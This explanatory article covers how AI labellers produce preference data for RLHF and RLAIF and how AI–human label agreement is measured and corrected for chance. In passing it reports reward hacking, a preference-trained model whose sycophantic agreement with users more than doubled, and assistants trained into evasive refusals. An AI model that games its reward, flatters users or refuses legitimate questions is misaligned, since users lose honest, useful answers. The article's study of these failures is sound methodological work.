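# AI–human label agreement as evidence for the quality of synthetic alignment data

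## How AI-labelled preference data is made and what its quality can mean

Developers use preference data to adjust a language model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. Each item, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label that marks one response as better. The labels steer the model towards answers that are, for instance, more helpful or less harmful. People supplied the labels at first, but since late 2022 developers have given much of this work to other language models. They often defend the resulting labels by reporting AI–human agreement, the share of the model's labels that match human ones. The term "AI labeller" refers to the labelling model together with its instructions, since the same model can label differently under different instructions.

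How much an agreement figure is worth depends on what a label does once it enters the training set.

### One pair, from prompt to policy

In an invented example, a user complains that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks what to put in its food to keep it quiet. A developer gives this prompt twice to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and gets two responses. Response A is a one-line refusal. Response B also declines, but it explains that a sedative could kill the dog, suggests keeping a record of the noise to show the neighbour or the local council, and ends by telling the user that their feelings are valid. A labeller reads both and marks one as better.

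From many thousands of such pairs the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

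Here $N$ is the number of pairs. For pair $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ is the response that the label marks as better, and $y_i^{-}$ is the other response. The reward model's score is $r_\phi$, and $\Delta_i$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts this difference into the reward model's probability that the label is right. If both responses score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, using only the label and not the labeller's reasons. If the label favours A, only the other pairs in the set can show whether A was preferred because it was short, because it refused or because it left out the consolation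 at the end.

The last stage changes the policy, the language model that the developer actually wants to improve. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lee and colleagues write the objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[(1-\beta)\,r_\phi(y|x) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^{SFT}(y|x)\big)\Big]$$

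where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi^{SFT}$ the fine-tuned model from which it started. The $D_{KL}$ term grows as the policy moves away from that starting point, and $\beta$ (0.05 in their experiments) sets the price of moving. Without such a price the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. No labeller, human or otherwise, sees the responses that the policy writes at this stage. The dog pair influences them only through whatever the reward model has generalised from it.

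Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the one above, but it replaces the score with a multiple of the log-ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The label still determines which response in each pair training favours.

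### Replacing the annotator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label the pairs. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's labels instead, and every step after labelling can stay the same.

Lee and colleagues at Google used PaLM 2, the company's 2023 language model family, as their AI labeller. Their prompt contained a task description, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text with its two candidate responses. They recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to answering "1" or "2", rather than a written verdict. Because the model tended to favour a response based on its position, they repeated each query with the responses swapped and averaged the two results.

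The outcome is a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4, and it changes what the reward model learns. With a hard label the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With a soft label of 0.6 it is lowest at a gap of about 0.4 points, and with one of 0.95 at about 2.9. A hesitant label thus pulls the scores apart only a little. (Lee and colleagues also tried a variant without pairs or a reward model, in which the labelling model scores each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning.)

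RLAIF goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, and to do so without human labels for harmlessness. They began with a model trained only to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, criticised its own answers against a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, and this model then produced the pairs.

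For each pair of responses, a separate feedback model received the conversation, the two responses as options, and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the constitution. Under one of these principles, the preferred response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for the two options became the soft label. One reward model was then trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled this way and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. The reinforcement learning that followed was ordinary RLHF. People therefore judged helpfulness pair by pair, but shaped the harmlessness labels through the principles and a few worked examples.

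### AI labels in 2025 and 2026

Current pipelines are more mixed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a preference set of about 260,000 prompts for the family's chat model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses that pipeline, 125,000 of the pairs carry labels from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that chose the preferred and rejected responses from a pool generated by 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs had no labeller. The developers paired a response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) with one from a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B) and marked the large model's response as better. The premise of this method, called "delta learning", is that a model learns more from the gap in quality between two responses than from the absolute quality of either.

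The Swiss developers of Apertus, another open model, kept closer to the constitutional design (*Apertus*, 2025). For prompts on uncontroversial topics, they took scores from an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs curated by people and AI together. For prompts on moral, political and cultural controversies, they wrote a charter of 11 articles and had Qwen3-32B rate each response from 1 to 9 for adherence to it, then rank the five best in head-to-head comparisons.

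The developers asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article, and on average 97.3% of those with an opinion said yes (90.8% if neutral answers are included). The survey measured support for the principles, but it didn't test whether the same people would have rated the responses as Qwen3-32B did. To test the ratings, the developers had a model make good responses worse step by step and checked whether the scores followed the known order. This shows that the judge can distinguish a response from a damaged copy of it, which is probably easier than choosing between two competent answers to a divisive question.

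Anthropic still works from a constitution. The new one it introduced for its Claude models in January 2026 replaces the earlier list of standalone principles with long explanations of the reasons behind them. According to the post introducing it, Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses". In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic also describes training on documents in line with the constitution and on model-written conversations.

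### Three meanings of a good label

The developers in these examples wanted different things from a label. Some would call a label good if it matches human annotators' judgment of the pair. Others would call it good if it follows the intended standard, which is the criterion the labels are supposed to apply, such as a guideline or a constitution. A label may also be good because training on it, along with the rest of the set, produces a better policy.

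The three can differ on the dog pair. Suppose the developer's guideline is to prefer, between two equally harmless responses, the one that engages with the user and explains its refusal. Suppose also that the annotators saw only the question "Which response is more harmless?", not the guideline, and all chose A because a one-line refusal can't hurt anyone. An AI labeller that follows the guideline and chooses B then lowers the agreement figure, whereas choosing A would match the annotators but break the guideline.

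Both labels may be wrong for training the policy. If winning responses throughout the training set tend to end with the same consoling sentence as B, labelling B the winner further trains the reward model to reward the sentence itself, and the policy may learn to add it to every response. Labelling A the winner trains the policy to refuse curtly. The developer might do best to leave the pair out or delete B's last line before labelling.

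Both halves of this example have counterparts in the work of Bai and colleagues. In their earlier human-labelled data, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant trained on that data often refused to discuss controversial subjects. The researchers attribute this mainly to their own instruction, which asked only for the more harmless response. When they later compared finished policies, they told evaluators to prefer answers that were not evasive. An AI labeller that agreed perfectly with the old labels would have reproduced the fault. The consoling sentence also appeared in their work, where policies trained for too long on the AI-labelled data told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. The researchers attribute this to over-training, not to particular labels.

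*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) criticizes treating human judgments as ground truth, and extends the criticism to written standards such as constitutions. People readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and their support can depend on the wording. For example, "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may draw different levels of support. The high approval of the Swiss charter is open to this objection. Still, a developer can make progress on determining whether labels follow a guideline while people dispute whether the guideline deserves to be followed.

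The effect on the policy is the hardest of the three to attribute to labels. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on an existing preference set from the Olmo 3 project, built from pairs of strong and weak responses. At first, this training lowered the model's benchmark accuracy. After the developers switched off two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's sub-networks, training on the same pairs with the same labels improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning. A better labeller also doesn't guarantee a better policy. When the Olmo 3 developers first replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge and renewed the pool of models that wrote the responses, they saw no gains and even some harm, though the judge may not be the cause because they made both changes at once. Policy quality also has more than one dimension. The 2026 analysis of the Olmo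 3 pipeline found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, its tendency to go along with the user, more than doubled after preference training.

### Why agreement became the usual evidence

Developers can measure agreement between AI and human labels with little work, before they train anything. Lee and colleagues compared eleven designs of the labelling prompt for summarization, using between 3,000 and 4,000 examples for each of their tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic had already released datasets with human labels, so each comparison required only a run of the labelling model. To judge the finished policies, they had to train reward models, run reinforcement learning for eight epochs and collect about 18,000 human ratings, which would be impractical to repeat for every prompt wording. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, but a developer who had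 to train a policy for each candidate labeller would soon spend the saving.

Measuring agreement also spares the developer from writing down a standard precise enough to check labels against. Bai and colleagues made that effort on a small scale when they tested their labelling models on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked themselves. Some were designed so that the evasive answer was wrong. Such a test comes closer to the intended standard than crowdworkers' labels do, but somebody has to write every item and justify every ranking.

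Papers still cite agreement between AI and human labels, but more cautiously than before. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites GPT-4's agreement with human preferences in its short history of AI labellers, but also cites a finding that model judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on adversarial prompts unlike those in ordinary use. The paper uses the AI judge as a point of comparison and does not treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth.

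The agreement calculation also discards the AI labeller's confidence, which training uses. Lee and colleagues round each soft label to a plain choice before computing agreement, so 0.6 and 0.99 count the same. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from the same labels rounded to 0 or 1. When their feedback model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it became overconfident, and they improved the policy by restricting the feedback model's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. Neither adjustment changes which response is preferred, so neither could have changed an agreement figure.

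An agreement figure directly measures how well the labels match the annotators' judgments, at least for the people and pairs in the sample. Developers who cite it in defence of a dataset usually also want it to support the claim that the labels follow the intended standard, or that training on them will produce a better policy. Lee and colleagues hypothesized that higher agreement leads to better policies, and tested this on only two policies. Which of these three meanings does a high agreement figure support, and under what conditions?

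## Collecting human labels and calculating agreement

Published agreement figures can differ widely even for the same labelling model. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same label as a human annotator on 59.7% of pairs, while *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reported average agreement of about 84%. Both teams also trained models on the GPT-4 labels they were checking. To judge either number, a reader needs to know which pairs the team picked, who labelled them, which answers the annotators could give and how the team calculated the percentage from those answers.

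### Which pairs to label

People can label only a small part of a large dataset, so the developer has to choose a sample. The most informative sample is a random draw from the pairs the AI has labelled for training. Jin and colleagues drew 300 prompts from their own Chinese-language dataset, each with one pair of responses. Cui and colleagues used 400 pairs, but only 100 came from UltraFeedback, the dataset they were building. The other 300 came from the test sets of three benchmarks, on which GPT-4 was comparing finished chatbots. The 59.7% agreement rate covers all 400 pairs, so it doesn't show how often people agreed with GPT-4 on UltraFeedback alone.

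Many benchmarks already come with human labels, and they let developers compare several labellers on the same pairs. But a benchmark's prompts may be unlike those in the training set, and a labelling model's own training data may have included a public benchmark and its labels. Lee and colleagues avoided the mismatch in prompts by relabelling the OpenAI and Anthropic datasets and then training on them. For each task, they measured agreement on a random 10% to 15% of the training data.

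The developer also has to decide what to do with unclear pairs. The annotators of the summarization dataset had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues calculated agreement only on pairs scored 1, 2, 8 or 9. They did not filter the dialogue tasks this way, so their agreement figures for summaries and for helpfulness are not directly comparable. They also trained the reward model on the full training split, including unclear pairs, so the summarization figure covers only the clearer part of the training data. Such a filter very probably raises agreement, since disagreement among human annotators was the strongest predictor of AI–human agreement across the four tasks in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025). A developer can keep the unclear pairs, record the annotators' confidence and report agreement with and without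 them.

Some pairs also drop out because the model fails to return a usable label. Jin and colleagues excluded these pairs when calculating agreement. No model failed on more than seven of the 300 pairs, so counting the failures as disagreements would have lowered any model's agreement figure by about two percentage points at most. The drop could be larger for a model that fails more often. Excluding these pairs is reasonable if the developer also excludes them from training.

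### Who labels them, and what the annotators see

Crowdworkers are the cheapest source of human labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected about 6,000 judgments from 26 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for $1,000. The workers first passed a qualification test and studied solved examples. They received the same guidelines as the models, so disagreements between workers and models can't come from different instructions, as the disagreement over the dog pair did.

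Cui and colleagues recruited students, and Jin and colleagues recruited three doctoral students with research interests in computer science. The prompts in the second study came from a list of 724 university subjects, ranging from the humanities to engineering. Outside their own field, the annotators may have had to judge answers by how well they read, and a language model can also favour an answer because it is fluent. High agreement would then be weak evidence that either the annotators or the model had recognised the correct answer.

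Experts can settle some of these cases. In the UltraFeedback study, GPT-4 gave the researchers' own model fewer ties and more losses than the students did on coding, mathematics and logic questions. Cui and colleagues therefore asked another expert to work out the correct answers. A model won if it alone was right, and two models tied if both were right or both were wrong. The resulting shares of wins, ties and losses (42.1%, 26.3% and 31.6%) were close to those from the students' votes, which suggests that GPT-4 had misjudged the answers. However, similar totals don't prove that the students were right on each question.

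Labels from the people who wrote the guideline come closest to the intended standard, but they are few and busy. If they have spent weeks adjusting the AI labeller's prompt, their own judgements may have shifted towards its labels, so it helps if at least one of them did not work on the prompt.

The developer has to decide whether to show annotators the AI label. Correcting a label is quicker than writing one from scratch, and Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* that little was lost by showing it. They had used DeepSeek-V3 to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and tones. Two annotators first checked and corrected its labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with the model and with each other was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers hid the model's labels, they saw "only a slight decrease" in agreement, but the work took about 50% longer. They showed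 the labels again for the next 160 texts.

That is weak evidence for showing the label. Two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the researchers don't report the size of the decrease. A much larger experiment at MIT suggests the label should be hidden. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 410 crowdworkers, most of whom assigned themes to excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, the crowd chose only 40% of the themes it had suggested. When they could, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions.

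GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines the share of its themes that the crowd also chose with the share of the crowd's themes that it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though the model had not changed. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19. Annotators adopted the suggestions even when told they came from an AI. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful.

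Choosing themes from a long list leaves more room for suggestion than choosing between two responses, so the effect on preference pairs may be smaller. A developer who wants to measure agreement should still hide the AI label. Showing it makes sense if the developer wants to repair the dataset, but the repaired labels can't be an independent check on the AI labeller.

It also helps to hide which model wrote each response from both human and AI labellers. In one test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five language models compared two summaries by the same model, with one attributed to a language model and the other to traditional machine learning. Under the basic prompt, this false attribution moved between 29% and 51% of the judges' probability towards the verdict that the attribution favoured, and almost none the other way.

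### Ties, ratings and rankings

When neither response is better but annotators must choose one, their labels are guesses, which an AI labeller can match only by luck. A "tie" option removes these guesses, but people and models may use it at different rates. On one benchmark in the UltraFeedback study, the human majority called 17.6% of pairs a tie, and GPT-4 called 8.8% a tie. In the study by Jin and colleagues, annotators could choose "Tie", whereas the models scored both responses on four qualities, with the responses shown in both orders. The researchers averaged these scores, so a model could produce a tie only if the two averages were exactly equal.

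The developer then has to decide how to score ties. Cui and colleagues treated a tie as a third label that had to match exactly. Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when one side answered "equal" and the other named a winner. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 60.5% agreement with the majority of three annotators on 500 pairs, and a fourth annotator reached 62.7%.

Half credit favors raters who often answer "equal". In the same study's human rankings, 30.9% of the pairs were equal. A rater who answered "equal" every time without reading anything would get full credit on those pairs and half credit on the rest, for a score of about 65%, which is higher than that of either GPT-3.5-Turbo or the fourth annotator.

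The prompt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo no option to declare a tie, but the researchers recorded "equal" whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses, which happened on 47.1% of pairs. People choose "equal" when two responses seem equally good, so an agreement figure that mixes their ties with the model's inconsistent answers is hard to interpret. One alternative is to calculate agreement only on pairs where both the person and the model chose a winner, and to report the share of ties alongside it. This also fits the usual reward-model loss, which needs a winner. Bansal and colleagues removed the "equal" pairs before training on rankings.

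Annotators can also score each response separately, leaving the developer to infer the preference from the scores. To test whether such ratings lead to the same labels as direct comparisons, Bansal and colleagues collected both for the same pairs, with ratings from 1 to 7. The labels differed on 59.4% of 500 pairs for people and on 58% of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two percentages, but its tables add up to the figures as given here.) In a smaller check with GPT-4, the labels differed on 50% of pairs.

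Much of this disagreement comes from ties. Human labels from the two formats favoured opposite responses on 14.2% of pairs, and on another 45% one format produced a winner and the other an "equal". About 80% of responses scored above 4, so many pairs got the same rating. But even when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. In one such case, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them separately marked it down for being dense and for not following the task.

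Different people did the rating and the ranking, so some of the human disagreement must come from differences between individuals. That can't explain the result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did both. The format evidently affects the label, so a fair test of training labels should ask people for judgments in the same format the AI labeller used. The UltraFeedback study didn't do this. To build the dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses at a time from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities, but the annotators who checked it chose between win, tie and lose. In preliminary experiments, Jin and colleagues found that models scoring responses one at a time often gave similar responses the same score, so they showed the models both responses together.

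### From soft labels to a percentage

Once the human labels are in, the basic calculation is short. Lee and colleagues define agreement, which they call AI labeller alignment, as

$$z_{acc} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j} P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^{H}_{i}\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the number of pairs, $P^{AI}_{i,j}$ is the probability that the AI labeller gives to response $j$ of pair $i$, and $p^{H}_{i}$ is the response that the human preferred. The $\arg\max$ is the response with the higher probability. The bracket equals 1 if that is also the human's choice and 0 otherwise, and the formula averages these values over all pairs.

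The probabilities in the formula are averages over both response orders. For example, the labeller might give response A a probability of 0.90 when A is shown first, but only 0.40 when B is shown first. The averages are then 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, which the $\arg\max$ turns into a vote for A. If the human also preferred A, the pair counts as a full agreement.

In this example the labeller preferred whichever response came first both times, but the final label doesn't show this. Lee and colleagues measured how often this happened on the summarization task with three sizes of PaLM 2.

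| AI labeller | Same position preferred in both orders | Usual position in those cases | AI–human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | first (94%) | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | second (91%) | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | second (99%) | 62.7% |

The smallest model chose the same position in both orders 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random answers, but it chose the second position in 99% of those cases, which indicates a strong lean. It still reached 62.7% agreement because averaging its preferences over the two orders cancels a constant lean. If the model prefers the second response less strongly when the better response comes first, the average can still favour the better response. When a developer queries the labeller in only one order, the lean is not cancelled and biases the training labels. It is therefore worth reporting how often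 swapping the order changes the preferred response, alongside the agreement figure. These rates are for models from 2023, and a developer should measure the rate again for any newer labeller.

The wording of the labelling prompt had a smaller effect. In the table below, a "base" prompt contains only the question of which response is better, while a "detailed" one resembles the instructions that human annotators receive. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the comparison in writing before answering, and the examples are solved cases included in the prompt. PaLM 2 L produced all the labels.

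| Labelling prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% |
| Base with reasoning, no examples | 77.5% | 69.1% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% | 67.6% |
| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | not tested |
| Detailed with reasoning, no examples | 78.0% | 67.8% |
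| Detailed with reasoning, 1 example | 77.4% | 67.4% |
| Detailed with reasoning, 2 examples | 76.8% | 67.4% |

For summaries, the best prompt raised agreement by 1.9 points over the plainest one. For helpfulness, the same two prompts both reached 67.8%. Adding solved examples tended to lower agreement on both tasks. Lee and colleagues suspected at first that they had picked poor examples, so they ran the one-example base prompt for summaries ten times with a random example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, no better than using no example.

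They then used the best prompt for each task to label the training data. If a developer picks the best of eleven prompts and reports its score on the same pairs, that score slightly overstates agreement, because luck probably contributed to it. Choosing the prompt on one half of the pairs and measuring agreement on the other half removes this bias.

"The human label" in the formula also needs a definition. In the UltraFeedback study, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time on average and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time, using the same pairs and the same labels. Taking a majority removes some of each person's mistakes and idiosyncrasies. Either figure can be legitimate, but comparing a majority figure from one study with an individual figure from another is not.

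### Correcting for chance

Two raters who ignore the responses altogether will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this level:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k h_k$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, depends on how often each rater uses each label. The AI labeller gives label $k$ to a share $a_k$ of the items, and the human gives it to a share $h_k$. Kappa is 0 if the raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

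Chance agreement is easiest to calculate for preference pairs without ties. If the developer has shuffled the responses, each rater should choose the first one about half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 78% then gives a kappa of (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.56, and the 67.8% for helpfulness gives 0.36. The 78% looks better than it is because raters choosing at random would already agree on about half the pairs.

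With three equally common labels, chance agreement falls to 33%, the figure Cui and colleagues state. Their 59.7% agreement then gives a kappa of (0.597 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.40. On the kappa scale, the gap between 59.7% and the 78% for summaries shrinks from 18 percentage points to 0.16, and 59.7% with ties is slightly better than 67.8% without them.

However, the three labels were probably not equally common. For the two benchmarks where Cui and colleagues report ties, the human majority chose a tie on 18% and 20% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 9% and 17%. At those rates, if wins were split evenly between the two responses, chance agreement would be 37% to 39% and kappa would be closer to 0.35. A developer needs the actual label frequencies to calculate kappa properly.

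Chance matters most when one label dominates, as in safety data where people judge single responses and most are harmless. Suppose that both the annotators and the AI labeller mark 90% of 1,000 responses as safe, and that they agree on 88%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. The counts make the problem plainer:

| | AI labeller: safe | AI labeller: harmful |
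|---|---|---|
| Annotators: safe | 840 | 60 |
| Annotators: harmful | 60 | 40 |

The AI labeller finds 40 of the 100 responses that the annotators consider harmful. A labeller that marked everything as safe would find none and have a kappa of 0, yet it would agree with the annotators on 90% of responses, compared with 88% for the AI labeller.

Kappa depends on the label frequencies, so the same labeller can get a different kappa on a sample with more harmful responses, even if it catches the same share of them. Some researchers instead use positive specific agreement, which leaves out the items that both raters mark as negative. For the table above, it is 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 60 + 60) = 0.40. Langner and colleagues chose this measure because many of their emotion labels apply to few texts, and they report 0.80 to 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and each annotator. The table of four counts is more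 useful than any single measure because a reader can calculate all of these measures from it.

### How many pairs are enough

An agreement figure from a sample is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of pairs. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

$$p_o \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. At 78% agreement, 300 pairs leave a margin of about ±4.7 points, and 3,000 pairs leave about ±1.5. Ten times as many labels narrow the interval by a factor of only about three. If Cui and colleagues had reported agreement with one annotator on the 100 pairs from UltraFeedback alone, a result near 60% would have carried a margin of almost ten points. For balanced pairs without ties, the margin on kappa is twice as wide: with 300 pairs, a kappa of 0.56 could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.47 to 0.65.

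The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Five responses to one prompt make ten pairs, but a labeller that has misunderstood the prompt may get many of them wrong. Taking one pair per prompt, as Jin and colleagues did, avoids this problem. If the sample has several pairs per prompt, the developer can estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole prompts and recalculating agreement.

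Comparing two labellers requires a different calculation. Lee and colleagues obtained 76.1% agreement with their plainest summary prompt and 78.0% with the best one. If each prompt had labelled a separate sample of 3,000 pairs, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±2.1 points, which is larger than the 1.9-point difference itself. But both prompts labelled the same pairs, so the comparison depends only on the pairs where one prompt matched the human label and the other didn't.

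McNemar's test uses just those pairs. Let $b$ be the number that only the better prompt gets right and $c$ the number that only the plainer one gets right. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value beyond about ±1.96 would be unusual if the prompts were equally good. A lead of 1.9 points on 3,000 pairs means that $b - c$ is 57. If the two prompts differ on about 300 pairs, with $b$ = 178 and $c$ = 121, then $z$ is 3.3 and the lead is very unlikely to be luck. If they differ on about 900, with $b$ = 478 and $c$ = 421, $z$ is 1.9 and the lead is doubtful. The two percentages are the same in both cases. A developer who saves each labeller's verdict on every pair can run this test in a minute, while a reader who has only the percentages can't run it at all.

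### What lies behind TaP's 84%

TaP's figure is an average across three annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the first on 78.9% of pairs, the second on 88.6% and the third on 83.6%. TaP also tested five open models released in 2024, and agreement across all six models ranged from 74.3% (Qwen2-72B-Instruct with the first annotator) to 90.3% (DeepSeek V2.5 with the second). Changing the annotator moved GPT-4's agreement by almost ten points, while changing the model moved agreement with any one annotator by at most about seven and a half. With only one annotator, the result would therefore have depended more on who was recruited than on which model did the labelling. The models agreed with one another on 90% to 96% of pairs, which is higher than almost all of their agreement rates with the annotators.

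This result is still much higher than UltraFeedback's after correcting for chance agreement. An agreement of 84% gives a kappa of about 0.76 if the three answers were equally common and about 0.67 if ties hardly occurred, compared with 0.40 or less for UltraFeedback. The choice of pairs may explain more of the difference. Jin and colleagues generated responses with 65 models, the largest with several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and then grouped the responses to pick five dissimilar ones for each prompt. Many of the resulting pairs were probably easy to judge. Agreement among the human annotators supports this explanation, since they agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs in this study and only about 56% in the UltraFeedback study. That gap is nearly as large as the gap in GPT-4's agreement with humans.

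## Separating easy items from contested ones

An agreement figure averages over easy items, which almost everyone labels the same way, and contested items, on which careful annotators disagree. TaP's 84% agreement is probably due in large part to the many easy pairs in its sample. Two AI labellers can also have the same average agreement but very different rates on easy and contested items.

Suppose 70% of the pairs in a sample are easy and 30% are contested. Labeller 1 matches the human label on 95% of the easy pairs and 50% of the contested ones, where it does no better than a coin. Labeller 2 manages 90% and 61.7%. Both average 81.5%, since 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 and 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 61.7 come to the same number. With a different mix, the tie disappears:

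| Share of contested pairs | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 75.9% |

A developer who tests both labellers on a sample with few contested pairs will choose Labeller 1, which is the wrong choice if half the training pairs are contested.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on three public benchmarks. According to a summary of the paper, a judge's rank could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. The share of contested items is only one possible cause, because the benchmarks also differ in subject matter and in where their labels come from.

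The remedy is to report agreement for each group separately. A reader can then calculate the average for any mix:

$$z = \sum_s w_s z_s$$

Here $z_s$ is the agreement in group $s$, and $w_s$ is that group's share of the data of interest, normally the training set. The developer can label extra contested pairs because the weights correct for the imbalance.

### The ceiling on contested items

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the other. An AI labeller can match a randomly chosen annotator at most 60% of the time, by always choosing the more popular response. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with each other only 52% of the time, because they both choose the popular response with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose the other with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

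On items where annotators split 60 to 40, an AI labeller can exceed human–human agreement (how often two annotators give the same label) by eight points just by consistently choosing the majority label, without judging any better than people do. If annotators are unanimous on the easy 70% of a sample and split 60 to 40 on the rest, human–human agreement is 85.6% and the highest agreement a labeller can reach is 88%. A labeller at 81.5% is then 6.5 points below the best possible score, rather than the 18.5 points suggested by a comparison with 100%.

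Labeller 2's 61.7% on contested pairs is above this ceiling. It could reach that figure only if the splits were less even or if the developer compared it with a majority instead of a single annotator. When three annotators come from a population that splits 60 to 40, their majority favours the popular response with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.648 \quad \text{for } p = 0.6$$

and with five annotators the probability is 68.3%. The ceiling rises accordingly, but about a third of the "majority" labels still represent the minority view.

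On contested pairs, random guessing agrees with a single annotator 50% of the time, and the best possible labeller agrees only 60% of the time. A random sample of 300 pairs with 30% contested contains only 90 contested pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ±10 points, as large as the gap between random guessing and the best possible score. Reducing the margin to ±3 points takes more than 1,000 contested pairs.

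An AI labeller can also fall below the ceiling by choosing the correct answer when most annotators choose the wrong one. If 60% of annotators prefer the wrong solution to a mathematics problem because it reads better, a labeller that picks the correct one will match a randomly chosen annotator only 40% of the time.

### Why careful annotators differ

The reason annotators disagreed affects how much a low score on contested items should worry a developer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that kept each annotator's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in rating.

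"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

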